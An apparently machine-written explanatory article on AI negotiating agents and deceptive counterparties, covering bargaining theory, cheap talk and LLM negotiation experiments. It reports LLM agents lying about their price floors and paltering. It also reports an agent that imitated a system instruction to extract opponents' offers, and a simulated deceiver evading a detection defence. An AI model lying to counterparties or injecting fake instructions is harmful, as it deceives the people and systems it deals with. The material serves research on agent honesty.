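# How AI Negotiators Handle Deceptive Counterparties

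## Bargaining, private information and the ways a counterparty can mislead

An AI negotiator is a computer program that bargains over a price or a contract on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The other side, whether human or program, is its counterparty. Newer negotiators run on a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. The model becomes an agent when a developer lets it take actions such as sending messages, making or accepting offers, and walking away. Each side knows things the other would like to know, especially the worst terms it would accept, and can profit by misrepresenting them. An agent will therefore lose its principal money if it believes everything it reads, and miss good deals if it believes nothing.

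An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next move from everything it has seen so far. Written instructions can change the policy. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so whether an agent bargained gently or ruthlessly depended only on its instructions. Training changes the policy more durably. The agent plays many practice negotiations, and a program gives each outcome a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make moves that led to high scores more likely.

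Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), citing Pactum's website, reports that Walmart has used Pactum's agent to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Vertice (2026), which sells purchasing software, claims more than 4,000 live negotiations for its own agent. Pactum and Vertice are describing their own products, which may differ considerably in how much freedom they have. In the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Walmart now using AI for some vendor deals* (2023), Mary Lacity, a professor who had studied Walmart's system, said Pactum's bot would not generate options beyond what the buyer found acceptable. A supplier who lies to such a bot can gain only terms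 the buyer has already approved, so a liar has more opportunity with a language model that composes its own offers.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models negotiated freely in natural language on behalf of 69 employees, trading the employees' real belongings. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human approving the terms. However, the employees were trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not set out to make the market adversarial.

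### The price of a bag of rice

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, explain bargaining with a kilogram of white rice. The buyer can get the same rice on the open market for $2.00 and so will pay no more than that. The seller can sell it on the open market for $1.00 and will take no less. These limits are the two parties' reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. The dollar between them is the surplus, which the two gain by trading with each other and lose if they fail to agree. Any price between $1.00 and $2.00 leaves both at least as well off as no deal would, and the choice of price decides only who gets how much of the dollar:

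seller's share = (price − seller's limit) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

At a price of $1.50, each side gets half the surplus. At $1.80, the seller gets 80% and the buyer 20%. The formula also works when the buyer overpays. At $2.10, the seller's share is 110% and the buyer's is minus 10%, because the buyer has paid ten cents more than the market price.

Economists often use the even split as a reference point. John Nash's bargaining solution picks the price at which the product of the two gains is largest. For the rice that price is $1.50, where the product is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, compared with 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 at $1.80. How far a price falls from $1.50 doesn't show whether either side was honest, because a patient, honest seller may get $1.80 and a dishonest one may have to settle for $1.30.

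A reservation price depends on what a party would do after a "no". Negotiation scholars call this the party's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, a term that Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton introduced in *Getting to Yes*. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, corrects some common misreadings of the term. A BATNA can be a negotiated deal with somebody else, it can change during a negotiation, and every party has one, since refusing always leads to some outcome, however unpleasant. Sebenius advises accepting no deal worth less than the expected value of what would follow a refusal.

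Misleading talk can change the most a buyer is willing to pay, as well as where the price falls within the bargaining range. In the rice example, suppose the buyer hears of a second stall and thinks there is a one in two chance that it is selling at $1.60. Otherwise, the buyer would have to pay the market price of $2.00. The buyer would then expect to pay $1.80 on average by refusing the current offer, so the buyer's limit drops to $1.80 and the surplus to 80 cents. A seller who persuades the buyer that the second stall has closed pushes the limit back up to $2.00.

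Each party to a negotiation usually knows only its own limit, the worst price it would accept. If both knew both limits, they could mislead each other about little except the goods. In experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, an uninformed buyer's agent was told only that the seller's limit for the rice was between $1.20 and $2.10. It had to infer anything more precise from the offers and messages the seller chose to send. Game theorists predict that when only one party lacks this information, the other can take most of the surplus. They also have formal results on how much the uninformed party should believe of what the other says.

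The share of the surplus can also serve as a training reward. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used it to train agents to bargain. They scored each practice negotiation by the trained agent's share, or zero if there was no deal. A seller's agent would score 0.5 for selling the rice at $1.50 and 0.8 for selling it at $1.80. The score depends only on the price, so a lie that raises the price from $1.50 to $1.80 raises the score as much as an honest argument that does the same.

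### Five ways to mislead

Suppose the buyer has offered $1.40 and the seller wants $1.80. The seller's crudest move is to lie about its limit by saying, "I can't take less than $1.70." Miceli-Barone and colleagues show a negotiation in which a seller's agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 misstated its costs twice and claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its real one. Buyers can likewise understate the most they can pay ("$1.20 is all I'm allowed to spend"). A counterparty can rarely check these claims, because the limit is in the principal's head or in the agent's private instructions.

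The seller can also mislead with a true statement. "Three people have asked me about this bag since this morning" may be accurate even if all three left when they heard it cost more than a dollar. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016), in *Artful Paltering*, call this paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. Their example is a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate and truthfully tells her that the post drew more than 100 résumés and that he interviewed the ten strongest applicants. Fact-checking won't expose a palter, so the buyer has to ask about what the statement leaves out, in this case what the three people offered.

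A negotiator can evade a question without lying. When a buyer asks what the seller paid for the rice, the seller might reply, "Let's talk about how many bags you need." This is arguably not wrong, since few people think a negotiator has to reveal its cost price. Researchers classify such conduct differently. Rogers and colleagues count a failure to disclose relevant information as a lie by omission when it misleads, as when a job candidate remarks that there must be many other qualified people and the recruiter keeps quiet. Miceli-Barone and colleagues grade honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for full helpfulness even against one's own interest. They put misleading truths at 1 and withholding without lying at 2, the neutral midpoint. Much depends on whether the silence supports a belief that the speaker knows is false. When a seller openly refuses to answer, the buyer at least knows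 that the information is missing.

Concealing a defect can bring about a trade that should never have happened, whereas a lie about the limit changes how the two sides split the gains from a worthwhile trade, or prevents that trade altogether. For example, the seller might not mention that the rice got damp in storage. If the buyer would pay only 80 cents for damp rice, and the seller can still get a dollar for it elsewhere, no price suits them both. A sale at $1.50 leaves the buyer 70 cents worse off. People are far more likely to admit a defect when asked directly, though some of them lie. Rogers and colleagues cite an experiment by Schweitzer and Croson on the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which no buyer who failed to ask directly learned of the fault.

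Manipulation influences the buyer through something other than relevant reasons. "Yes or no, this second, or I pack up" is pressure, and "my children's dinner depends on this" is an appeal to pity. A seller who falsely claims that market rules require buyers to state their maximum first is inventing an authority, so the manipulation is also a lie. A software agent can claim false authority by imitating a system instruction. MIT Sloan reports that an agent named Inject+Voss did this in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran. Its message asked counterparties to list their offers from opening to best and final, and assured them that the answers "will not be visible to me".

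Manipulation is sometimes hard to tell from a colourful style. One participant in Project Deal wanted an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent described wiping away a tear and got a folding bike for $65, when the owner's agent had suggested about $75. It is impossible to say whether the tear helped lower the price, because the same message pointed out that the tires and the latch needed work, which is a good reason to pay less.

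### What intuition, suspicion and ethical judgement would look like

People credit good human negotiators with intuition, suspicion and a sense of right and wrong. These words can imply too much when applied to a language model, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues caution that even "lying" and "believing" are metaphors when used to describe their agents. The words are still useful if each refers to something an observer could find in a transcript or a price.

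Intuition can mean responding to cues that fall short of proof. For example, a grain seller might lower the price by ten cents before the buyer objects, or answer a question about damp by praising the grain. An agent shows intuition if it responds to such a cue by changing its next move, such as repeating the question or holding its offer. To test for this, a researcher needs to run the same negotiation with and without the cue.

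Suspicion is narrower than general distrust. It means discounting a claim because the speaker gains if the listener believes it. A seller who says "I can't take less than $1.70" makes more money if the buyer believes it, but one who says "The other bag is just as good and costs less" makes less. A suspicious buyer discounts the first claim and mostly accepts the second, while a buyer who rejects both will overpay. The nearest published measure is the credulity scale that Miceli-Barone and colleagues use, which runs from 0 for an agent that ignores its opponent's claims, through 2 for one that evaluates them critically, to 4 for one that trusts them even against its own interest. The scale measures how readily an agent accepts claims it cannot verify, but not whether the agent considers who profits from them.

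Ethical judgement means recognising conduct as wrong and choosing a proportionate response, including restraint in one's own tactics. A buyer's agent that walks away over an exaggerated floor when it could have had the rice at $1.60 has cost its principal 40 cents, and for conduct that many people regard as ordinary haggling. Hidden damp is more serious and may justify refusing the deal and warning the principal. People disagree about where to draw these lines, and their own position in the negotiation affects their view. Rogers and colleagues found that people who palter think it more ethical than lying outright, while the people they misled, once they learned the truth, judged the two much alike. The victims also judged a palter more harshly when it answered a direct question. An agent that condemns a trick only when it is the victim has shown little ethical judgement. A test has to look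 at what the agent does next as well as at what it condemns, because a buyer's agent that catches the seller lying about the floor can reply with a lie about its own budget, and may well get a better price by doing so.

A negotiating agent can guard against a misleading message in three steps: noticing the deception, discounting the claim, and acting on the doubt. Suppose a buyer's agent estimates the seller's floor at about $1.10, and the seller then claims it can't go below $1.70. The agent notices the deception if it marks the claim as doubtful, which researchers can check by asking it or reading its reasoning. It discounts the claim if its estimate stays near $1.10, and it acts on the doubt if it keeps its next bid low, asks for evidence, or leaves. An agent can fail at any one of these steps while managing the others. For example, it can write in its private notes that the seller is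 probably bluffing and then bid $1.75, either because its estimate rose anyway or because it put too much weight on closing the deal.

An agent can also get good prices without noticing deception. NegoMate, the agent that won the competition, worked out its walk-away thresholds before each negotiation. An agent with a threshold of $2.00 won't pay $2.10 for the rice, however persuasive the seller is, but the seller could still persuade it to pay $1.95.

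An agent's messages and prices can diverge because agents often produce them separately. In the protocol that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used, each agent submits a number and a message in every round, and a deal closes at the midpoint once the bid reaches the asking price. A buyer's agent can write "that sounds fair" about a price and still bid less. In their trials, agents that did not know the other side's limit wrote mildly trusting messages to counterparties that knew theirs, yet still won more than half of the surplus on average. These agents looked a little gullible in their messages but shrewd in their prices, and neither measure shows whether they had noticed that anyone was misleading them.

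## How much a counterparty's claim should be believed

A buyer who hears "I can't take less than $1.80" has to weigh how often sellers would say this when it is true against how often they would say it when it is false. If all sellers would say it, the buyer learns nothing from it, however sincere it sounds. Game theorists study this problem with an idealised bargainer that wants only the best expected result for its principal and has correct expectations about how often people lie. No real agent knows that much, but researchers can use the ideal as a standard for judging whether an agent is too trusting or too suspicious.

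### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk when it is free to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. Most claims about a party's own price limit are cheap talk. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, that every such situation has a "babbling" equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In the babbling equilibrium, the listener ignores the messages, so the speaker has no reason to make them informative, and the listener is therefore right to ignore them. If the speaker wants a yes whatever the truth is, every equilibrium is as uninformative as babbling.

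Messages can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly agree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the speaker then reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose a wholesaler knows how many bags of rice a shop will sell this month, while the shopkeeper knows only that any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The shopkeeper wants to order exactly what will sell. The wholesaler wants the order to be exactly ten bags larger, because a shopkeeper left with too much spoiled rice won't order again. If the shopkeeper trusted exact figures, the wholesaler would add ten to each one. The shopkeeper would learn to subtract ten, and the wholesaler would start adding twenty.

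A vaguer message avoids this spiral. The wholesaler says only whether the number is below or above 30, and the shopkeeper orders the average for that range, which is 15 or 65. If the true number is exactly 30, the wholesaler would like an order of 40, which is 25 bags away from both 15 and 65, so it has no preference between them. It prefers an order of 15 for any lower number and 65 for any higher one, so it gains nothing by sending the wrong message. Wolitzky's equation for this kind of case implies that the dividing line drops by two bags for each extra bag the wholesaler wants, so at 25 extra bags the line reaches zero and talk becomes useless.

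A seller naming its lowest price has even less in common with the buyer, since it wants more money whatever the rice cost. But the same seller may be worth believing about something else. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, wants to sell one, and doesn't care which. The buyer's value for each good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. If the seller names the better good, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer is better off too. The advice is believable because the seller gains nothing by naming the worse good. That would change if the worse good were more profitable, and Wolitzky warns that even slight preferences like this might determine what the seller says.

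### A claim about cost, step by step

Suppose a bag of rice cost the seller either $1.20 or $1.80, with equal odds, and the seller will accept any price that covers the cost. A high-cost seller always says "my cost is high". A low-cost seller says the same with probability q and otherwise admits the truth. Out of 200 sellers, 100 have high costs, and all of them say "high". Of the 100 with low costs, 100q say it too. The chance that a seller who says "high" is telling the truth is therefore:

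100 ÷ (100 + 100q) = 1 ÷ (1 + q)

Suppose half of sellers have high costs, and all of them tell the buyer so. If half the low-cost sellers lie and say the same, the claim is true two times in three. If all the low-cost sellers lie, it is true half the time, so the buyer learns nothing from it.

The buyer will pay up to $2.00 and can make one final offer. Only two offers make sense. An offer of $1.80 suits both kinds of seller and gains the buyer 20 cents for certain. An offer of $1.20 would gain 80 cents, but only a low-cost seller will accept it, and the chance of facing one is q ÷ (1 + q). The lower offer is better on average when:

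0.80 × q ÷ (1 + q) > 0.20

Multiplying both sides by (1 + q) gives 0.80q > 0.20 + 0.20q. Subtracting 0.20q leaves 0.60q > 0.20, so q must be greater than 1/3.

| Share of low-cost sellers who lie (q) | Chance the claim is true | Average gain from offering $1.80 | Average gain from offering $1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 cents | 0 cents |
| 0.1 | 91% | 20 cents | 7 cents |
| 1/3 | 75% | 20 cents | 20 cents |
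| 0.5 | 67% | 20 cents | 27 cents |
| 1 | 50% | 20 cents | 40 cents |

The buyer should offer $1.80 only if it is at least 75% sure the seller's claim is true. When half the low-cost sellers lie, this seller is probably honest, but the buyer is still less than 75% sure and should offer $1.20. The cut-off depends on how much the buyer would lose if the deal failed. If the buyer's limit were $2.60 instead of $2.00, offering $1.80 would gain 80 cents for certain. Offering $1.20 would gain $1.40 at most half the time, or 70 cents on average. That buyer should therefore offer $1.80 even if every low-cost seller lies. Researchers need to know an agent's limit before they can call it gullible for paying $1.80.

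If buyers offer $1.80 to any seller who says its cost is high, a low-cost seller gains 60 cents by lying, so every low-cost seller will lie. A buyer who expects this offers $1.20 to everybody, and the claim no longer affects the price. An honest high-cost seller then loses a sale that would have produced 20 cents of surplus, because it can't prove its cost.

A liar usually risks a penalty or a bad reputation. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where lying carries no such risk, as one end of a continuum, with facts that a speaker can withhold but not falsify at the other. In the rice example, if lying costs a low-cost seller more than 60 cents on average, none will lie and the buyer can take the claim at face value. A $2.40 penalty with a one-in-four chance of discovery would just cancel the gain from lying.

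If the cost of lying is smaller, low-cost sellers lie exactly a third of the time. If they lied less, buyers would always offer $1.80, so lying would be profitable. If they lied more, buyers would never offer $1.80, and liars would bear the cost for nothing. Raising the cost of a lie from 10 cents to 50 would not change how often these sellers lie, but buyers would offer $1.80 more often.

### Silence about something checkable

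In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began the study of facts that a speaker can hide but not fake. Suppose a laboratory has tested a bag of rice for damp. Depending on the result, the rice is worth $0.80, $1.20, $1.60 or $2.00 to a buyer, with equal odds. The seller has the lab's certificate and can show it at no cost or withhold it. Buyers compete, so each bag sells for what they expect it to be worth.

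If buyers treat silence as a sign of average rice, they will pay $1.40 for it. Sellers whose rice is worth $1.60 or $2.00 then do better by showing their certificates. Only the sellers of $0.80 and $1.20 rice stay silent, and their rice is worth $1.00 on average. Once buyers realise this, the seller of the $1.20 rice shows a certificate too. Silence now means that the rice is worth $0.80. Economists call this process unravelling.

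The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has a certificate. Suppose half of all sellers never had their rice tested. These sellers are silent because they have nothing to show, and their rice is worth $1.40 on average. The tested sellers who stay silent are those with the two worst grades, worth $1.00 on average. There are half as many of them, so rice from a silent seller is worth about $1.27 on average. Silence still lowers the buyer's estimate, but by much less than it would if the buyer knew the seller had a certificate.

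If a buyer's agent asks whether the rice got damp and the seller talks only about its fine flavour, the agent should lower its valuation. It should lower it further the more certain it is that the seller knows the answer and could easily prove it. A seller's refusal to reveal a minimum price means much less, because even a seller with a high minimum usually can't prove it.

In experiments by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people were not sceptical enough of silence. In the rice example, a buyer who made this mistake and kept paying silent sellers $1.40 would lose 40 cents a bag on average. Sellers of better grades would have shown their certificates, so the buyer would get only the two worst grades.

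### What theory predicts when one side knows more

The buyer in the cost example knew less than the seller but had the very valuable right to make the final offer. A party that both knows more and makes the final offer should take most of the surplus. For example, a seller who knows that the buyer's limit is $2.00 can ask for $1.99 and refuse to negotiate. Miceli-Barone and colleagues credit this prediction to William Samuelson's 1984 analysis of take-it-or-leave-it offers. They also cite Grossman and Perry's 1986 work on delay as a signal. A seller with a low cost loses more by postponing a profitable sale, so a willingness to wait suggests that the cost is high. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' own trials, language models reversed the predicted advantage, though the rules gave neither side the sole right to a final offer.

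When each side knows only its own limit, some good deals are likely to fail. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no bargaining rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade if both sides must join willingly and find it best to be honest. Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $1.00 to $2.00. Each names one price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, a buyer with a limit of $1.60 bids $1.48, and a seller with a limit of $1.40 asks for $1.52. Each has exaggerated through its offer without saying anything false, and they miss a trade that would have gained them 20 cents between them. Under these strategies, the two trade only if the buyer's limit is at least 25 cents above the seller's.

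This theorem applies only when there is real doubt about whether a worthwhile trade exists. In the rice trials that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran, the seller's minimum was never above $2.10 and the buyer's maximum was never below it. Both sides could therefore always accept $2.10, so the theorem does not explain any failure to agree.

An agent can also learn from what a counterparty accepts and refuses, which is harder to fake than talk because refusing a good offer means giving up a gain. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents in a game in which three players traded coloured chips. Each player's values for most of the chips were private. The agents started with a probability for every set of values the other players might have, and ruled out any set that an acceptance or refusal contradicted. They then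 proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. Groups of these agents gained more surplus than groups of people or of language models, although they rejected many of each other's proposals. However, they assumed that a player accepts any trade that leaves it better off, so a counterparty who refused a good offer to seem hard to please would have misled them.

### Counterparties that predict how the listener reasons

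A deceiver needs a model of the listener's reasoning to exploit an assumption like that. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), first released as *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024), simulates such deceivers and a defence against them. Each agent has a level, set by how deeply it models other agents. A level −1 agent just reacts to what happened last. A level 0 agent assumes its counterparty is at level −1 and predicts its reactions. A level 1 agent assumes its counterparty is at level 0, so it can predict what that counterparty will conclude from each move. No agent can correctly model one at a higher level than its own.

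The agents played twelve rounds of a game in which a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The level-0 receiver expected one of three types of sender. One made random offers. The other two started low and raised their offers after each refusal, until they reached the smallest share they would keep, 10% for one and 50% for the other. Refusing a low offer from either of these two can bring a better one, but refusing a random sender gains nothing, so the receiver does best to accept whatever a random sender offers.

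A level 1 sender can exploit this policy by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which the two senders that start low would be very unlikely to make. Once the receiver infers that the sender is random, the sender cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting, because a random sender is as likely to make that run of small offers as any other. The deceiver keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on its minimum share. Unlike the buyer in the cost example, who allowed for liars through q, the receiver does not include a deceiver in its list of possible senders. It applies the rules of probability correctly, but no amount of evidence can lead it to infer that the sender is a deceiver.

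Alon and colleagues propose a defence that does not require the receiver to understand the trick. The receiver simulates 200 runs of offers from each of the three kinds of sender on its list and compares them with the offers it has received. It measures repetition with a file-compression program, since a run of near-identical offers compresses much better than a typical random one. It also checks whether its total earnings fall within the range expected from each kind of sender. When it has ruled out all three, it concludes that it is facing something it can't model and refuses every later offer, which reduces both sides' earnings.

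The deceiver in these simulations knows exactly how the defence works and anticipates the threat, so it varies its offers and gives the receiver more. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The deceiver still pretends to be random, so the defence makes deception less profitable but does not stop it.

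### When suspicion goes too far

The same defence can harm a receiver that sets it too strictly. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings. Under strict ones, the receiver mistook a truly random sender for an impostor, refused everything and missed out on money it could have earned. Against the deceiver that would settle for a small share, some combinations cut the receiver's earnings to less than half of what it made with no defence. No combination worked best against every sender. Their alarm also goes off when the receiver earns more than it expected, so an unusually generous counterparty can trigger it.

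An agent can also become too suspicious by assuming that its counterparty is cleverer than it is. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a friend who fails to wave back in the street. The friend probably didn't see you. More elaborate explanations are that the friend saw you and ignored you, or even followed you there to upset you. In the paper's simulations of the same money-sharing game, agents that modelled their partners too deeply wrongly concluded that sincere partners were tricking them and lost money as a result. This happened only when they took the partner's actions to be intentional. An oversensitive alarm doesn't model the other side's motives, so loosening its settings might be enough. An agent that is too suspicious in this way would instead need to take seriously the possibility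 that its counterparty is simple or careless.

In the cost example, the buyer can lose money by believing the seller too little or too much. Suppose only one low-cost seller in ten lies, but the buyer assumes that they all do. The buyer answers "my cost is high" with an offer of $1.20 and gains 7 cents on average, when offering $1.80 would have gained 20 cents. If all low-cost sellers lie and the buyer believes them, it gains 20 cents instead of 40.

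To judge a counterparty's claims, an agent needs a realistic estimate of how many counterparties lie and a model of the speaker's incentives, which helps it separate self-serving claims from honest advice. Its decision then has to take both into account. For example, a buyer with a $2.00 limit that correctly estimates a two-in-three chance that the seller's claim is true, and then offers $1.80 because the seller is probably honest, gives up nearly 7 cents a bag on average.

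## How credulous language models are when they bargain

Unlike the buyer in the cost example, a language model bargaining for a real principal has no figure for the share of sellers who lie, so it must judge each claim from its instructions and the conversation. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested how models do this, using them as released, with no extra training in bargaining. These were the trials in which uninformed agents sounded a little gullible but got good prices. Their trust may have cost them nothing, or less than they gained in some other way.

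### Sixteen hundred negotiations over groceries

The goods were ten items such as rice, bread, bananas, soap and tuna, none worth more than $5 to either side. In each trial, a program drew the seller's limit at random from the lower half of the item's price range and the buyer's limit from the upper half. For rice, the lower half was $1.20 to $2.10 and the upper half was $2.10 to $3.00.

Five models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba. Each bargained against a copy of itself. In every round, both agents wrote a short private note on strategy, then simultaneously sent each other a message and a price. Deals closed halfway between the bid and the asking price. If the agents had not agreed after six rounds, both scored zero.

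The researchers varied what they told the agents. In one set of trials they told both agents both limits, and in another they told each agent only its own. In the remaining two sets, they told either the seller or the buyer both limits, and gave its counterparty only its own limit and a range containing the other agent's. They ran eight trials for each item under each of these four conditions, for a total of 320 per model and 1,600 in all.

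GPT-5.2 then judged each transcript, with access to both true limits but not the private notes. It scored informed agents for honesty and uninformed agents for credulity on the 0-to-4 scales described earlier, where 2 is neutral.

When only one side was informed, that side's average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26, close to the mark for claims that mislead without being outright lies. The uninformed side's average credulity score was between 2.25 and 2.69, partway from evaluating claims critically to trusting them without pushing back. The uninformed side nevertheless took most of the surplus with every model:

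| Model | Uninformed buyer's credulity | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's credulity | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.58 | 70% | 2.59 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.28 | 69% | 2.61 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.25 | 66% | 2.35 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 59% | 2.51 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.48 | 58% | 2.69 | 64% |

A failed negotiation counts as zero in these shares, but at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal in every condition, so failures barely affect the shares.

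Agents appeared warier when neither side knew the other's limit. Nine of the ten credulity scores were then below 2, with the lowest at 1.44, and the tenth, one of Qwen's two, was 2.05. This doesn't establish that agents are less wary of a better-informed counterparty. When the seller knew the buyer's limit, the buyer's instructions didn't mention it, so the buyer had no special reason for suspicion. The judge's instructions also differed between the two cases. In addition, a lack of pushback counts as a sign of trust on the judge's scale, so a buyer who has little to argue about because the offers are good may score as credulous.

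### Why the better-informed side does worse

Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain the price gaps in two conflicting ways. In their results section, they attribute the gaps to deceptive informed agents and credulous uninformed agents together. In their conclusion, they write that the informed side's misrepresentations were not credible enough to drive the price. The first explanation does not fit the results, because the uninformed side gained money. More credulous agents also did not do noticeably worse. Sonnet's uninformed buyers had the highest credulity score of any buyers and took the largest share, while Qwen's had the second highest and took the smallest. Across the ten pairs of figures in the table, the correlation between credulity and share is only about 0.14.

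The conclusion fits the figures better, but it explains only why the lies failed. If counterparties had ignored the lies, agents who knew the other side's limit should have done about as well as agents who didn't. They did much worse, so something about having this knowledge seems to have cost them money. Sonnet's sellers took 47% of the surplus when neither side knew the other's limit, but 29% when only they knew the other side's limit. With all five models, sellers who knew the buyer's limit took 15 to 19 percentage points less of the surplus than sellers who didn't. Buyers who knew the seller's limit took 6 to 21 points less than buyers who didn't.

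Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest anchoring as an explanation, meaning the pull of an opening number on later ones even when it carries no information. The informed agent concedes toward its counterparty's opening offer. That offer makes no factual claim, so the informed agent has nothing to doubt.

A rice example shows how knowing the buyer's limit could make this worse. Suppose the seller's limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, and the buyer opens at $1.20. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit might open at $3.00, since some buyers would pay that. If the two then concede at the same rate, they meet at $2.10 and split the surplus evenly. A seller who knows the limit might open at $2.55 instead. With equal concessions, they then meet at about $1.88, and the seller gets 25% of the surplus. A shrewder seller would hold out for a price just under $2.55, knowing that the buyer still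 gains by accepting.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues do not report average opening offers, so this mechanism is a guess. It does fit all five of the printed negotiations in which untrained agents needed more than one round to agree:

| Item and model | Uninformed side | Opening bid and asking price | Halfway point | Final price | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread, Opus 4.7 | Both | $1.50 and $3.20 | $2.35 | $2.30 | 74% |
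| Rice, Qwen3.5-9B | Seller | $2.30 and $2.65 | $2.48 | $2.44 | 71% |
| Water, Sonnet 4.6 | Seller | $3.50 and $4.75 | $4.13 | $4.10 | 58% |
| Bananas, GPT-5.2 | Both | $1.20 and $2.10 | $1.65 | $1.55 | 44% |
| Salt, GPT-5.2 | Both | $0.75 and $1.55 | $1.15 | $1.08 | 34% |

Every agreed price was within ten cents of the midpoint between the opening offers. In the two negotiations with an informed buyer, the buyer opened above a price it knew the seller would accept, bidding $2.30 for rice the seller would have sold for $2.08 and $3.50 for water the seller would have sold for $3.03. The bread seller falsely claimed a minimum of $2.30 and got that price. But splitting the difference between the opening offers would have given it $2.35, so the lie may have added nothing. Five hand-picked transcripts can't settle the matter, though the researchers chose them to illustrate honesty and credulity,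 not the effect of opening offers.

Other experiments have also found that opening offers influence final prices. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), Takenami, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o agents haggle over the price of an apartment. In one example, when the seller's agent opened at $2,750 instead of $2,550, the final price rose from $2,150 to $2,450. Higher opening offers led to higher prices, yet the buyers' agents were more satisfied in 32 of 50 cases, perhaps because they had won bigger concessions. Faced with the same opening offers, o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, paid less than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases. However, reasoning does not remove the disadvantage of being informed, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues found it in all three of their reasoning models. In the camera market of *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM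 Negotiators* (2026), average prices were lower when the buyer's agent made the first offer.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied supply contracts in which only the buyer knew whether demand for its product was high or low. The opening quantity had a correlation of 0.91 with the quantity in the final contract when the buyer opened, and 0.16 when the uninformed seller did. The buyer's opening quantity depended partly on its demand, which determines how much it is worth ordering, so the 0.91 correlation reflects both anchoring on the first number and useful information about demand.

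They also repeated their negotiations with numbers only, which gives a rough test of how much talk matters. Over nine models, buyers took an average of 53.5% of the surplus with messages and 54.8% without, but the effect varied widely between models. Buyers running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, took 40% with messages and 64% without, while buyers running on two of Google's three models took less without messages. Messages can therefore change prices a lot for some models, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lies, because removing messages also removes honest arguments and courtesies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had no such comparison, so their uninformed agents may have lost something through credulity but gained more from a favourable opening offer.

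The rules of bargaining also matter. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models in a game where buyer and seller took turns making offers instead of naming prices simultaneously. In the shortest version, one agent made a single offer and the other accepted or refused it. When the seller made the offer, telling it the buyer's exact limit raised its average gain with all ten models, compared with games in which both agents knew only that a worthwhile price existed. When the buyer made the offer, the same knowledge left the seller's gain unchanged or lower with nine of the ten. Language models can therefore exploit private information, much as theory predicts, when the rules give them the only offer. The reversal that Miceli-Barone and colleagues found may depend on rounds of simultaneous offers, which give an agent repeated chances to concede.

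### A false cost claim and some losing deals

Erdogan and colleagues also reproduce a negotiation in which the buyer's reasoning relied partly on the seller's false claims. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a limit of 26.6, and each knew only its own figure. The buyer offered 23.3 and then 25, and the seller replied each time that the price was below its cost. The seller's private explanation shows that it had calculated a profit of 2.6 on the second offer. The buyer then wrote privately that the seller's cost was "likely somewhat above 25", citing both the seller's statements and its high asking prices, and raised its offer to 26. The seller refused, again claiming that the offer was below its cost, and the game ended without a deal.

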